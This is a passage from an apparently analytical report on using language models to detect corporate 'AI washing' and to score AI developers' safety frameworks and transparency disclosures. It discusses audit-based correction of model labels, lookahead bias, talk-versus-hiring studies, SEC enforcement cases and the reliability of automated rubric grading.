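*ĝ* is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other facts about the document. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 otherwise. For an unaudited document, the corrected value is the prediction. Suppose a researcher audits 100 of 10,000 documents at random, so that *π* is 0.01, and finds an operational passage for which the prediction was 0. Its corrected value is 100, even though the question is yes-or-no, because that one document represents about 100 similar ones. Averages of the corrected values are still correct.

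The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. An audit of only flagged passages breaks this rule: it can measure precision but gives no information about the passages the model missed. Egami and colleagues also split the audited documents so that no document's human label is used to produce its own prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly assume that the model is independent of the audit data. To ensure this, a monitoring team can write its prompt using one set of labelled passages and keep a second set for the audit.

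### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Karasan's rule that two of three runs must agree filters out some random errors, but not errors that the model makes every time. If a model always reads "our platform is designed to use machine learning" as a statement of current use, it will make the same mistake in all three runs. Karasan therefore uses agreement to assign labels, not to estimate the probability that they are correct.

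*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how far agreement between answers can be trusted, using 265,000 model answers, with 50 samples per question. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the models gave highly consistent answers in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. These questions are much harder than labelling a sentence about AI, so the error rate doesn't carry over to labelling, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

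Asking a model to check its own output has a similar weakness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models by asking each to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether the result had it. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often were also more prone to physician-confirmed mistakes.

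A different model is a better check, though not an independent one. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often give the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link between the models, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong. Disagreement between models still helps to find doubtful passages for a person to check.

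### How the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

Researchers must choose a model and write a prompt, and equally reasonable choices can lead to different findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

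The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about 50 percent, compared with 53 percent for random labels. These figures average two error rates: how often the model's labels showed an effect when the human labels showed none, and how often they missed or reversed a real effect. Qwen2.5-7B, the model family and size that Karasan used, averaged 35 percent. It showed a false effect in 30 percent of the cases with no real effect, and missed or reversed 40 percent of the real effects. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. High agreement among human annotators did not predict a lower error rate.

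The strongest model in that test was GPT-4o, and today's leading models probably do better. But researchers still use small models because they are cheap and can run locally, as Karasan's study shows. That study's main comparison is more reliable than the 35 percent figure would suggest, because it is based on the human labels.

Someone who wanted a particular result could also look for a model and prompt that produced it. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7 percent. For hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent. A company that disliked its ranking in a monitoring report could probably find a reasonable-looking setup that improved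 it, and a critic could probably find one that made it worse. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model, prompt and settings in advance, and report every combination they tried.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models, including two small versions of GPT-5, to label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company. They used nine prompts per model and compared the labels with later stock returns. The strength of the relationship between labels and returns varied widely depending on the model and prompt, and its direction sometimes changed too.

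Both teams recommend human labels, but they disagree about how to use them. Ludwig and colleagues ran simulations on descriptions of 5,000 bills from the US Congress, of which 250 had human labels. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, whichever model and prompt they used, and were on average closer to the truth than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues found that about 20 percent of conclusions were wrong when they used 1,000 human labels alone, a lower share than with any method that included model labels. The corrections they tested prevented false effects but missed more real ones.

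The results may differ partly because the teams measured error differently. Ludwig and colleagues measured the distance from the true value, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about statistical significance, which can flip after a small change in the estimate. The teams also used different correction methods. A monitoring team does not have to resolve the disagreement in general, because it can calculate both intervals from its own audit and see which is narrower.

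### Models that remember what happened next

Another source of error is that a model may already know the outcome it is asked to forecast. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date of the jump, and asked whether the price went up or down. It assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher gave the model the original headline about the loan and asked for a forecast, a correct answer might show only that it remembered the outcome.

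Gao and colleagues test for this by asking the model about a company and a date, with the options "up", "down" and "unknown", and adding the probabilities of the first two. A total near 1 means the model has some memory of the outcome, or behaves as if it does. The average total was clearly above zero for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the data ended. In the training years, when the total was one standard deviation higher, headlines predicted returns about 32 percent more strongly than usual. This effect disappeared for later dates.

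*DatedGPT* (2026) uses twelve small models, each with training data that stops at the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. The return per standard deviation of a model's signal was 0.264 percentage points higher when its training data included the outcome period.

Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. For 10,000 financial headlines, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 with the instruction.

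Researchers have also tried hiding company names. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 read headlines better without the names, even for years in its training data. The model's general knowledge of the company distracted it from the news, which hurt its reading more than knowing the outcome helped.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with newer models. GPT-4o-mini predicted credit downgrades better from original earnings call transcripts than from versions without names and numbers. The calls took place after its training data ended, so it could not have remembered the results. Wu and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a company laying off 10,000 employees, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable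 technology company. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same. They also cite evidence that models can often work out the company from the remaining text.

Information about later events in a model's training data can bias its judgement of whether a 2021 promise was credible, for example if the data cover the company's collapse in 2023. It should matter little when the model judges whether a passage describes current use, because the answer is in the passage. If a team tests its system on companies that regulators have already punished for false AI claims, a high score may reflect only the model's recall of those cases, and the system could do much worse on new filings. A fairer test uses documents and outcomes from after the model's training data end, though there will be few of them. Separately, company names can affect a model's judgement because it may favour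 some companies over others.

### Estimating a total and accusing a company

The corrections in this section apply to totals. Karasan's audit shows that about 590 of the 3,049 flagged passages were wrong, but it doesn't identify them. The corrected totals are therefore good enough for estimating how common operational AI is, but not for making claims about a named company.

Suppose a monitoring system examines 1,000 companies, of which 5 percent make misleading AI claims, and has the same recall and specificity as Karasan's model. It would flag about 28 of the 50 misleading companies (56.6 percent) and about 26 of the 950 honest ones (2.7 percent).

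| | Misleading | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 26 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 924 | 946 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Nearly half of the flagged companies would be innocent, and the proportion would be higher if misleading companies were rarer. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at the same recall, specificity would have to be about 99.7 percent. This example probably overstates how accurate the model would be, because Karasan's model only had to identify what a passage says, which is easier than determining whether a company is misleading.

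If a system flags a company whenever any of the company's passages is flagged, the risk of a false flag also grows with the amount the company writes. If each harmless passage has a 2.7 percent chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a company with 20 harmless passages has a 42 percent chance of at least one false flag, and a company with 50 has a 75 percent chance. A system like this would mostly pick out companies that write a lot about AI. Karasan counts companies with at least one operational passage in a given year, but presents the result as exploratory because the correction for passages does not apply to counts of companies.

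### What human reviewers need to do

The example has only 54 flagged companies, so a person can check every flag before anyone names a company. The reviewer should not rely on the model's explanation of its label, because the model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong label.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer correctly judges 90 percent of both the justified and the unjustified flags, about 25 misleading companies and 3 honest ones would remain on the list. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy had to confirm each flag, about 23 misleading companies would remain and probably no honest ones. This assumes the two reviewers err independently, which they won't do on ambiguous passages. They should at least work separately and discuss their disagreements only after both have recorded a judgement.

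It also helps to hide the model's label from reviewers at first, as Karasan did for the first 200 passages. A reviewer who knows that the model flagged every case may look for reasons to confirm the flags. Mixing in some unflagged companies prevents this, and if the team draws them at random, it can also use them to estimate how many misleading companies the model misses. In the example, 22 of the 946 unflagged companies are misleading, so a random sample of 100 would contain only two or three. A reliable estimate of recall requires reviewing several hundred unflagged companies.

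## Detecting AI washing by comparing words with investment

A company's own words cannot prove that it uses AI, so researchers who study AI washing measure how much a company says about AI separately from how much it does with AI, judged by its staff, patents or spending. They then test whether companies that talk more about AI go on to hire or invent more. If they do not, some of the talk is probably empty.

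### The precedent in climate disclosure

Researchers had already used this design on corporate climate promises. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and commits the speaker to nothing. Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, measured it in the annual reports of large companies from 2010 to 2020. Their model, ClimateBERT, finds climate commitments and labels each one as specific or not. The cheap talk index is a simple ratio:

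cheap talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A company with 40 commitments, 26 of them vague, would score 0.65. Companies with higher scores had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Companies that investors had singled out for pressure on climate had lower scores.

The index would be easy to apply to AI because it needs only text. "We will bring AI to every part of the business" is vague in the same way as "we will become greener". Checking the index would be much harder for AI. Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and many companies follow an accounting standard for them, although some of the figures are estimates. AI use has no such unit or standard, so researchers count substitutes, such as employees with AI skills.

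### Talk and walk in US companies

The most detailed study of this kind is Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025), which shares its title with Simonian's report. Li calls the two measures "AI talk" and "AI walk". The full account is a draft from July 2025, and Li's 2026 conference poster has newer results but few details.

Li's sample has 20,135 observations, each covering one company in one quarter, from 721 listed US companies between the start of 2016 and mid-2024. Li left out technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than sell it. The sample also excludes companies with fewer than 100 employees in the résumé data and companies that never discussed AI.

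Talk comes from earnings calls. Li used only the managers' prepared remarks, which show what the company chose to say without prompting from analysts. For each year, Li trained word embeddings on the calls and took the 100 terms closest to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms and answered eight questions:

1. Is the company investing in AI?
2. Is it outsourcing AI work or collaborating on it?
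3. What does the investment focus on?
4. Does it require employees with AI skills?
5. Is the work past, current or planned?
6. Does the company offer specific evidence?
7. Do its claims match measurable outcomes?
8. Does it have a clear long-term plan for AI?

The July 2025 draft keeps a passage if the answers to questions 1 and 4 are "yes", the answer to question 2 is anything except "yes", and the answer to question 5 is "current". The other answers don't affect the score. Question 7 could not have helped much anyway, since the prompt tells the model to rely on the excerpt alone. Li then calculates:

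talk = 100 × Σ (similarity of term to "AI" × number of uses) / total words

Suppose a manager speaks 3,500 words and says "machine learning" three times (similarity 0.8) and "neural network" twice (similarity 0.55). The weighted count is 3.5 and the talk score is 0.1. That is a high score, because the average is 0.009 and at least three-quarters of firm-quarters score zero.

Walk comes from résumés collected by the data company Revelio Labs. A job counts as an AI position if its description contains a term from that year's AI list:

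walk = 100 × AI positions this quarter / all positions with descriptions last quarter

A company with 12 AI positions among 1,000 would score 1.2, against an average of 0.39.

The poster redefines talk as plans for in-house AI development, and it also uses a language model to check whether each job contributes to such development. The new definition of talk suits the test much better. If a company truthfully says that it *currently* has an AI team, there is no reason to expect the team to grow over the next two years. The draft's measure could therefore find no link between talk and later hiring even if every company told the truth. The draft is also inconsistent, because it filters for current work but justifies its two-year window on the grounds that most AI talk concerns plans.

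### What happened after the talk

Companies that talk more about AI do employ more AI staff. In the draft, when talk was one standard deviation higher, the AI share of the workforce was 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations higher two to eight quarters later. Cao and colleagues similarly found that AI disclosure in annual reports was closely related to AI job postings.

But big, established companies tend to do more of both. Li therefore added firm fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between companies by comparing each company with its own average. The link then disappeared. When a company talked about AI more than usual, its AI workforce did not grow afterwards. The estimates for the eight quarters range from −0.004 to 0.005 standard deviations, and the top of the widest confidence interval corresponds to only about two extra AI positions per 10,000.

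A noisy measure of talk would also produce estimates near zero, but the same measure did predict hiring within companies before 2019, which counts against this explanation. In that period, estimates at five of the eight lags were significant, at 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. After 2019, none was significant. The early result is based on only about five quarters per company, though. There was also little change within companies to predict. The regression explains 93 percent of the variation in walk with firm fixed effects and 27 percent without them, so most companies' AI share hardly moved relative to the differences between companies.

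Li checked the measures against patents. When walk was one standard deviation higher, companies filed roughly 25 percent more AI patents in the next quarter, and those patents were more valuable and more often cited. Companies with higher talk filed about 3 percent fewer. This supports walk as a measure of in-house AI research, but not of AI *use*, because a company that buys all its AI would have few AI staff and few AI patents.

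The two versions differ most on share prices. The table shows returns relative to the market for an increase of one standard deviation.

| | July 2025 draft | 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "talk" | Current in-house investment | Planned in-house development |
| Talk, three days around the earnings announcement | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk, about one year | +1.4%, or −1.2% if no AI staff in the next four quarters | −1.9% |
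| Walk, about one year | +25.2% | +9.3% |

The draft's text gives the three-day gain as 0.25 "basis point", but the poster confirms that it is 0.25%, which is a hundred times larger. This gain is small and fairly stable between versions. The one-year return to walk fell by almost two-thirds between versions, so its size is very uncertain. It also describes an unusual event, since a change of one standard deviation in the hiring regressions was about four times the typical movement left after the fixed effects and controls.

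Another weakness of the negative one-year figure in the draft is that Li identifies empty talk by what the company did in the following year. A company might announce an AI project in good faith, then lose its largest customer, cancel the project and see its shares fall. The data would show empty talk followed by a market penalty, even though the company had deceived no one.

Li found better evidence of a motive by comparing companies whose chief executives' wealth depended heavily on the share price with companies where it depended little. After the release of ChatGPT, talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group, while the difference in walk was at most 0.07. The poster also reports a test of companies about to sell new shares. On earnings calls within a week of an offering, they sharply increased their AI talk without increasing walk, and the market rewarded talk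 about seven times as much as usual. These companies might have been raising money for real AI projects, but then their AI workforces should have grown later.

Individual share prices can react far more strongly than Li's averages. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge* (Dhanorkar, 2026) discusses a shoe company whose shares rose sevenfold around its move into AI. Specialist investors seem more careful. In Li's draft, funds that focus on AI companies were more likely to hold a company with more AI staff, but no more likely to hold one that talked about AI and had no AI staff the following year.

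### Two studies of Chinese companies

Li's poster counts 246 "incidents" of AI washing up to mid-2022, in each of which a company talked about AI and then did no AI hiring for two years. No regulator or court confirmed them. Two studies from China add other kinds of evidence, but neither has a convincing set of confirmed cases.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, outside finance and information technology. They multiplied the frequency of AI terms by a score for exaggeration. A model that reads images and text produced the score by comparing the charts in company documents with the surrounding text. The score was lower for a diagram of a working system and higher for a stock picture beside grand language. On 500 documents, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81.

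Their results resemble Li's. Within a company, talk about AI did not predict later investment, and among companies with difficulty raising money the relationship was slightly negative. But their investment index combines the share of patents that are for inventions, spending on intangible assets and the share of pay that goes to technical staff, none of which is specific to AI. A drug company that hires chemists would score well, while a call centre that really had automated its calls might not.

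Wen and Guo label a firm-quarter as AI washing if its talk is in the top 30 percent of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters is in the bottom half. They report that 12.4 percent of firm-quarters meet this definition and take this as evidence that the practice is common. But if talk and investment were unrelated, 15 percent would meet it (0.30 × 0.50), so the percentage mostly reflects where they set the thresholds. They also compare it with a US figure of 10.8 percent, which they attribute to Li but which appears in neither Li's draft nor the poster.

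The companies with this pattern had also written more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, without later building related businesses. Such a history would be a sensible reason to review a company sooner, though it doesn't prove that the company's AI claims are false.

The second study, Wen and Guo's *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), presents AWASH, a system that extracts individual claims from a company's reports, finds related images and video, and judges whether they support or contradict each claim. It then checks patents, job advertisements, research spending and procurement records. On a test set from 2024 and 2025, AWASH had a precision of 0.891 and a recall of 0.874. Without the patents and other records, its combined score for precision and recall (F1) fell from 0.882 to 0.818, and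 with text alone it was 0.657.

These scores depend on the labels. A rule selected candidate firm-quarters with AI disclosure in the top 25% of the industry and AI investment in the bottom 25%. Six experts reviewed 6,000 of the candidates and 2,000 other cases, and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Since the final data contain 10,972 positive cases, the experts cannot have read all of them. The detector also uses data on patents and hiring, which is similar to the evidence behind the rule, so it will naturally do well at finding cases that the rule chose partly for low AI investment.

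AWASH is the only one of these studies to use regulatory findings, but its reported precision is inconsistent with its other figures. Wen and Guo report 1,247 firm-quarters in which China's securities regulator confirmed violations involving AI disclosures. They say their labels had a recall of 91.3 percent and a precision of 87.6 percent against these cases. At that recall, about 1,139 of the confirmed cases were labeled positive. There were 10,972 positive labels in total, so the precision would be about 10 percent. A precision of 87.6 percent would require a different comparison group, which they do not describe.

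The number of candidates is also hard to believe. The rule selected 21,847 of 88,412 firm-quarters, or 24.7 percent, when the most it could select was 25 percent. For that to happen, nearly all the companies that talked most about AI would have to be among the lowest investors. But in their other study, Wen and Guo found that companies that talked more about AI invested slightly more. Until someone explains these figures, the accuracy of AWASH is not a reliable guide to how well such a system would find real deception.

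One AWASH example shows how easily a detector can produce an unjustified score. A manufacturer said it had deployed AI defect detection on all 12 of its production lines, with 99.7 percent accuracy. AWASH found a contradiction in a company video that showed an inspector checking flagged parts by hand. The company also had no AI patents or AI job advertisements, and it received a risk score of 87 out of 100. But having a person check flagged parts is an ordinary way to run such a system, and the company could have bought the system from a supplier, which could explain the missing patents and job advertisements. The evidence justifies little more than asking the company about its claim.

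The system may still be useful for choosing those questions. In an experiment with 14 analysts from Chinese securities regulators, those who received its evidence reports finished 43 percent faster, and the share of true cases they detected was 28 percentage points higher.

### Why a gap may not be deception

The main problem with using hiring and patents as evidence is that companies can buy AI instead of building it, as the manufacturer illustrates. A retailer that pays for a customer service model may use AI every day without employing anyone who could build one. Li's filter removes passages in which a company says it outsources or collaborates, but keeps those that don't mention a supplier. As more companies use AI through subscriptions, the gap between how much they talk about AI and how many specialists they employ should widen even if every company is honest. This could explain part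 of the change Li found after 2019.

People update their résumés late, and many leave out job descriptions, which Li says is a particular problem for recent years. Employees also have reasons to exaggerate. If office workers add "AI" to their profiles because they use a chatbot, their employer's walk score rises, and a company that overstates its AI work looks better than it should. The poster also checks job descriptions, which should reduce this problem, although a résumé can describe work that never happened.

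Companies can also fail to carry out honest plans. In a review of AWASH's errors, 41 percent of the false positives were young AI companies with ambitious but sincere claims. Li's two-year wait before counting an incident helps with slow projects, but not with cancelled ones. To distinguish a cancelled plan from a false one, an investigator would need to know what managers believed when they spoke. Budgets, board papers or internal messages are better evidence of that than a later headcount.

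Some gaps appear because the measures being compared cover different things. *AI use and risk disclosure by investment advisers* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) found that 23.7 percent of 388 advisers disclosed AI use in their brochures, the documents in which US advisers describe their business to clients. In an industry survey, about 63 percent of firms were using or piloting AI. Chincholikar and Chawla do not treat the difference as concealment, because a firm can try out a chatbot for its emails without having anything material to tell clients. They also found a gap of 17.3 percentage points between AI disclosure in brochures and on websites, but it disappeared once they accounted for document length.

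Companies can also understate their AI work, for instance to keep it from competitors. *Caught up in the AI rat race* allows for this by ranking companies against their peers on both disclosed and actual AI investment. Ranking higher on disclosed than on actual investment suggests washing, and ranking lower suggests "hushing". The study finds that pressure from technologically advancing peers leads to washing, particularly where the market rewards it. Because it compares statements about past investment with actual investment, cancelled plans are less of a problem than in Li's poster. But the method can't detect exaggeration shared by a whole industry, because the ranks would stay the same if every company doubled its claims.

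Comparing what companies say about AI with their hiring also misses AI harms that they leave out of their filings. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* searches US securities filings for recorded AI incidents. Companies often wrote about AI risk in general but rarely identified the incident that had occurred.

A group average also cannot show that a particular company is AI washing. In Li's regressions, increases in AI talk were not followed by more AI staff on average, but some companies in the sample may have hired as they promised.

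### What proved real claims false

Enforcement cases provide examples of better evidence. In March 2024, the SEC announced its first two cases over AI washing, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning to analyse its clients' data and predict investments, but the SEC found that it had never developed this capability. The decisive evidence was Delphia's own admission to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had no such algorithm. A monitoring system could have found the claim and noted the lack of supporting detail, but it could not have confirmed that the software didn't exist.

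Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. It could not substantiate these claims when the SEC asked. Text analysis could have helped more here, because a claim to be first can be checked against other companies' documents. A search of older brochures might have turned up a regulated adviser that already offered AI-based advice. Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. Neither was publicly listed, so a system like Li's, which analyzes earnings calls, would have missed both.

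Chincholikar and Chawla built a text screen for AI washing from the language in the SEC's orders in these two cases and applied it to advisers' documents. The screen produced five matches, and on review they judged none of them to be an unsubstantiated promotional claim. The result shows that similarity to the wording of a false claim is weak evidence that a claim is false, because an honest company with a real system may describe it in the same words. It doesn't show that all the advisers' claims were true.

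Later cases involved hidden human labour. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas entered the orders by hand. Internal records of the automation rate could show whether his claim was true, but the company was private and published no annual report. Résumés might even have misled a detector, since a start-up can employ real AI engineers whose product does not work.

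Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, is a more promising case for text analysis. Presto said that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking. Its later filings mentioned workers abroad who assisted with orders, and in January 2025 the SEC found that most orders had needed human help. A system that stored old statements and compared them with new ones could have alerted a reviewer to the conflict between them, without any data on hiring or patents. But the system would have had to wait for Presto to disclose the workers, and it could not have shown on its own when the first statement became misleading.

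Private lawsuits are more numerous but are weaker evidence that a company's claims were false. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026), a Fortune commentary by a securities litigator, cites 51 AI-related class actions in the US over five years, a "significant majority" of which included allegations that the company had overstated its AI capabilities. For example, in early 2024 a short seller, who profits if a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. A class action followed and the shares fell 30 percent. Neither shows that the accusation was right, so a system trained on lawsuits as confirmed cases of AI washing would learn to predict which companies get sued.

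Weiner also observes that many disputes have moved on from whether the AI exists to whether it makes a difference to the business. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) discusses two such cases. Investors sued Opendoor, which uses an algorithm to price homes, and Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, alleging that the systems could not adjust to changing market conditions as the companies had suggested. Both companies had real models and people who built them, so comparing their talk with their AI staff would probably not have flagged them. To test such claims, a monitor would need to extract the promised performance from the text and compare it with results, such as the prices at which Opendoor resold its homes or the share of Upstart's borrowers who defaulted.

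## Scoring safety frameworks and model documentation

AI developers describe their risks and safeguards in safety frameworks and model documentation. Researchers compare these documents by scoring them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with rules for grading each one, like the marking scheme of an exam. They write the criteria, find the passages that bear on each, grade those passages, multiply each grade by a weight and add up the results:

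score = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ weights

The weights can decide which developer comes first, as in this invented example.

| Criterion | Weight | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the risk level at which it would stop development | 50 | 75% | 25% |
| Has outsiders test its models | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the release date of each model | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted score | | 52.5% | 47.5% |
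| Score with equal weights | | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The developers swap places although neither has changed a word of its documents.

### Two assessments by people

The most detailed assessment of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

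Each grade is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the topic and 50 if it addresses it with important gaps. "We may consider" gets a lower grade than "we will", so the rubric penalises vagueness that makes a promise impossible to test.

In the revised version of the study, Anthropic comes first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, an Emirati company, with 24. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The median is 18 percent, and Cohere is last with 8. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals. The scores also go out of date, as Anthropic's did when the company updated its framework in February 2026.

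One researcher graded three of the groups, another graded governance, and two more reviewed all the grades. The team published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 grades, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them. But a reviewer who has already seen a grade may be influenced by it, so the process doesn't measure how often two people grading separately would agree.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led from Stanford University, scores AI companies on their transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 equally weighted yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two team members separately scored all 1,300 company-indicator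 pairs and agreed on 89.4 percent. If both answered yes about 41 percent of the time, the rate in the final scores, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.78. They discussed their disagreements and then gave the companies a chance to respond.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the team had introduced 55 new indicators, changed 36 others and scored a different set of companies. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a harder test. Some of it reflects less disclosure, since OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

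Scores also depend on whether a company takes part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of companies agreed to fill in a report for the project when asked, down from 74 percent the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They can reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart, but they may also be more open to begin with.

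### What the AI agent did

Six companies sent no report: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The Index team searched these companies' public documents and also ran an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools. The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude 4 and could search the web and read PDFs.

For each indicator, the agent received a definition, the criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten searches, restricted to web domains the team had specified for the company. It then returned the evidence it found, a list of what was missing, a justification and a yes-or-no score. Team members compared this evidence with their own and put the relevant findings from both into the company's report. They assigned all the published scores themselves.

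The table shows the average number of indicators per company on which one side found more than the other.

| Part of the Index | Team found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (34 indicators) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Distribution and use (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best where companies spread information across many web pages, as they do with usage policies. People did better on data and computing power, which Wan and colleagues attribute to having to read a few technical documents closely. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but was not, and it took an expert to tell the difference.

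These figures measure how well the agent searched, not how well it graded. Information can also be relevant without meeting a criterion. For xAI, the agent found more relevant information than the team did on 13 indicators, but the company still scored only 14.

### Which documents the grader reads

A grader needs to look beyond the model card because developers spread their disclosures over several documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a language model to grade what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about 20 ethical topics, such as consent for training data, the wages of data workers and carbon emissions. When the grader read only the model cards, the average score was 1.77 out of 5. When it also read the documents that the cards and their metadata pointed to, the average rose to 2.82.

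The model card for OLMo 2, an open model, scored 0 for emissions, but its technical report scored 5 because it estimates that training the 7-billion-parameter version emitted about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The documents a monitor reads can also change whether disclosure appears to be improving or getting worse. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases in each model family and counted the large changes in disclosure. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements when they used only the model cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they used the fuller set of documents.

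Following links also introduces errors, because a linked paper may describe another model or an earlier version. A system has to record which release each document covers before it credits the evidence to a model.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the whole process, including the grading. They had examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 headings. A program that looked for fixed headings would miss most of it, so they used language models, in these steps:

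1. The system picks an AI model and goes through the rubric item by item.
2. For each item, such as tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), it writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity, a search service. Perplexity returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources.
3. Three language models separately grade the passages as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
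4. The majority grade becomes the grade for the item.
5. The system applies the weights and adds up the points.

Safety evaluation makes up 25 percent of the weight, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 20 percent. Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 subsections, but their table has 36 rows. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

The 50 models lost the most points on the item for deception tests, 148 out of a possible 200 (4 per model). But the sample included vision models, and a missing deception test matters little for a system that only classifies images.

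Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human grades. They write that they validated the system on many kinds of models, but this shows only that it runs on them, not that its grades are right. A majority vote doesn't show that either, because language models often make the same mistakes. They also don't say how many points "mentioned" earns. A developer that mentions every topic and explains none would score 50 percent if "mentioned" earns half the points and 0 if it earns nothing. Finally, they don't explain what happens when the three models give three different grades.

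Checking the grades would take little work. Scoring 50 models on 36 items produces 1,800 grades, and two people could regrade a random 200 of them from the same passages.

### How closely models match human graders

Other studies have made such comparisons, with mixed results. ES-Trace used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model from Google, as the grader. The model answered five questions about each topic, starting with whether the document mentions the topic and ending with whether it gives something a reader could verify, such as a link or a figure. The score was the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". The model had to quote a passage for every "yes", and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the text.

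Two of the researchers graded 80 cases separately and gave the same score in 79 percent of them. The model's score matched a person's in 69 percent. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the model and the people. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, although with only 80 cases the test could have missed a moderate difference.

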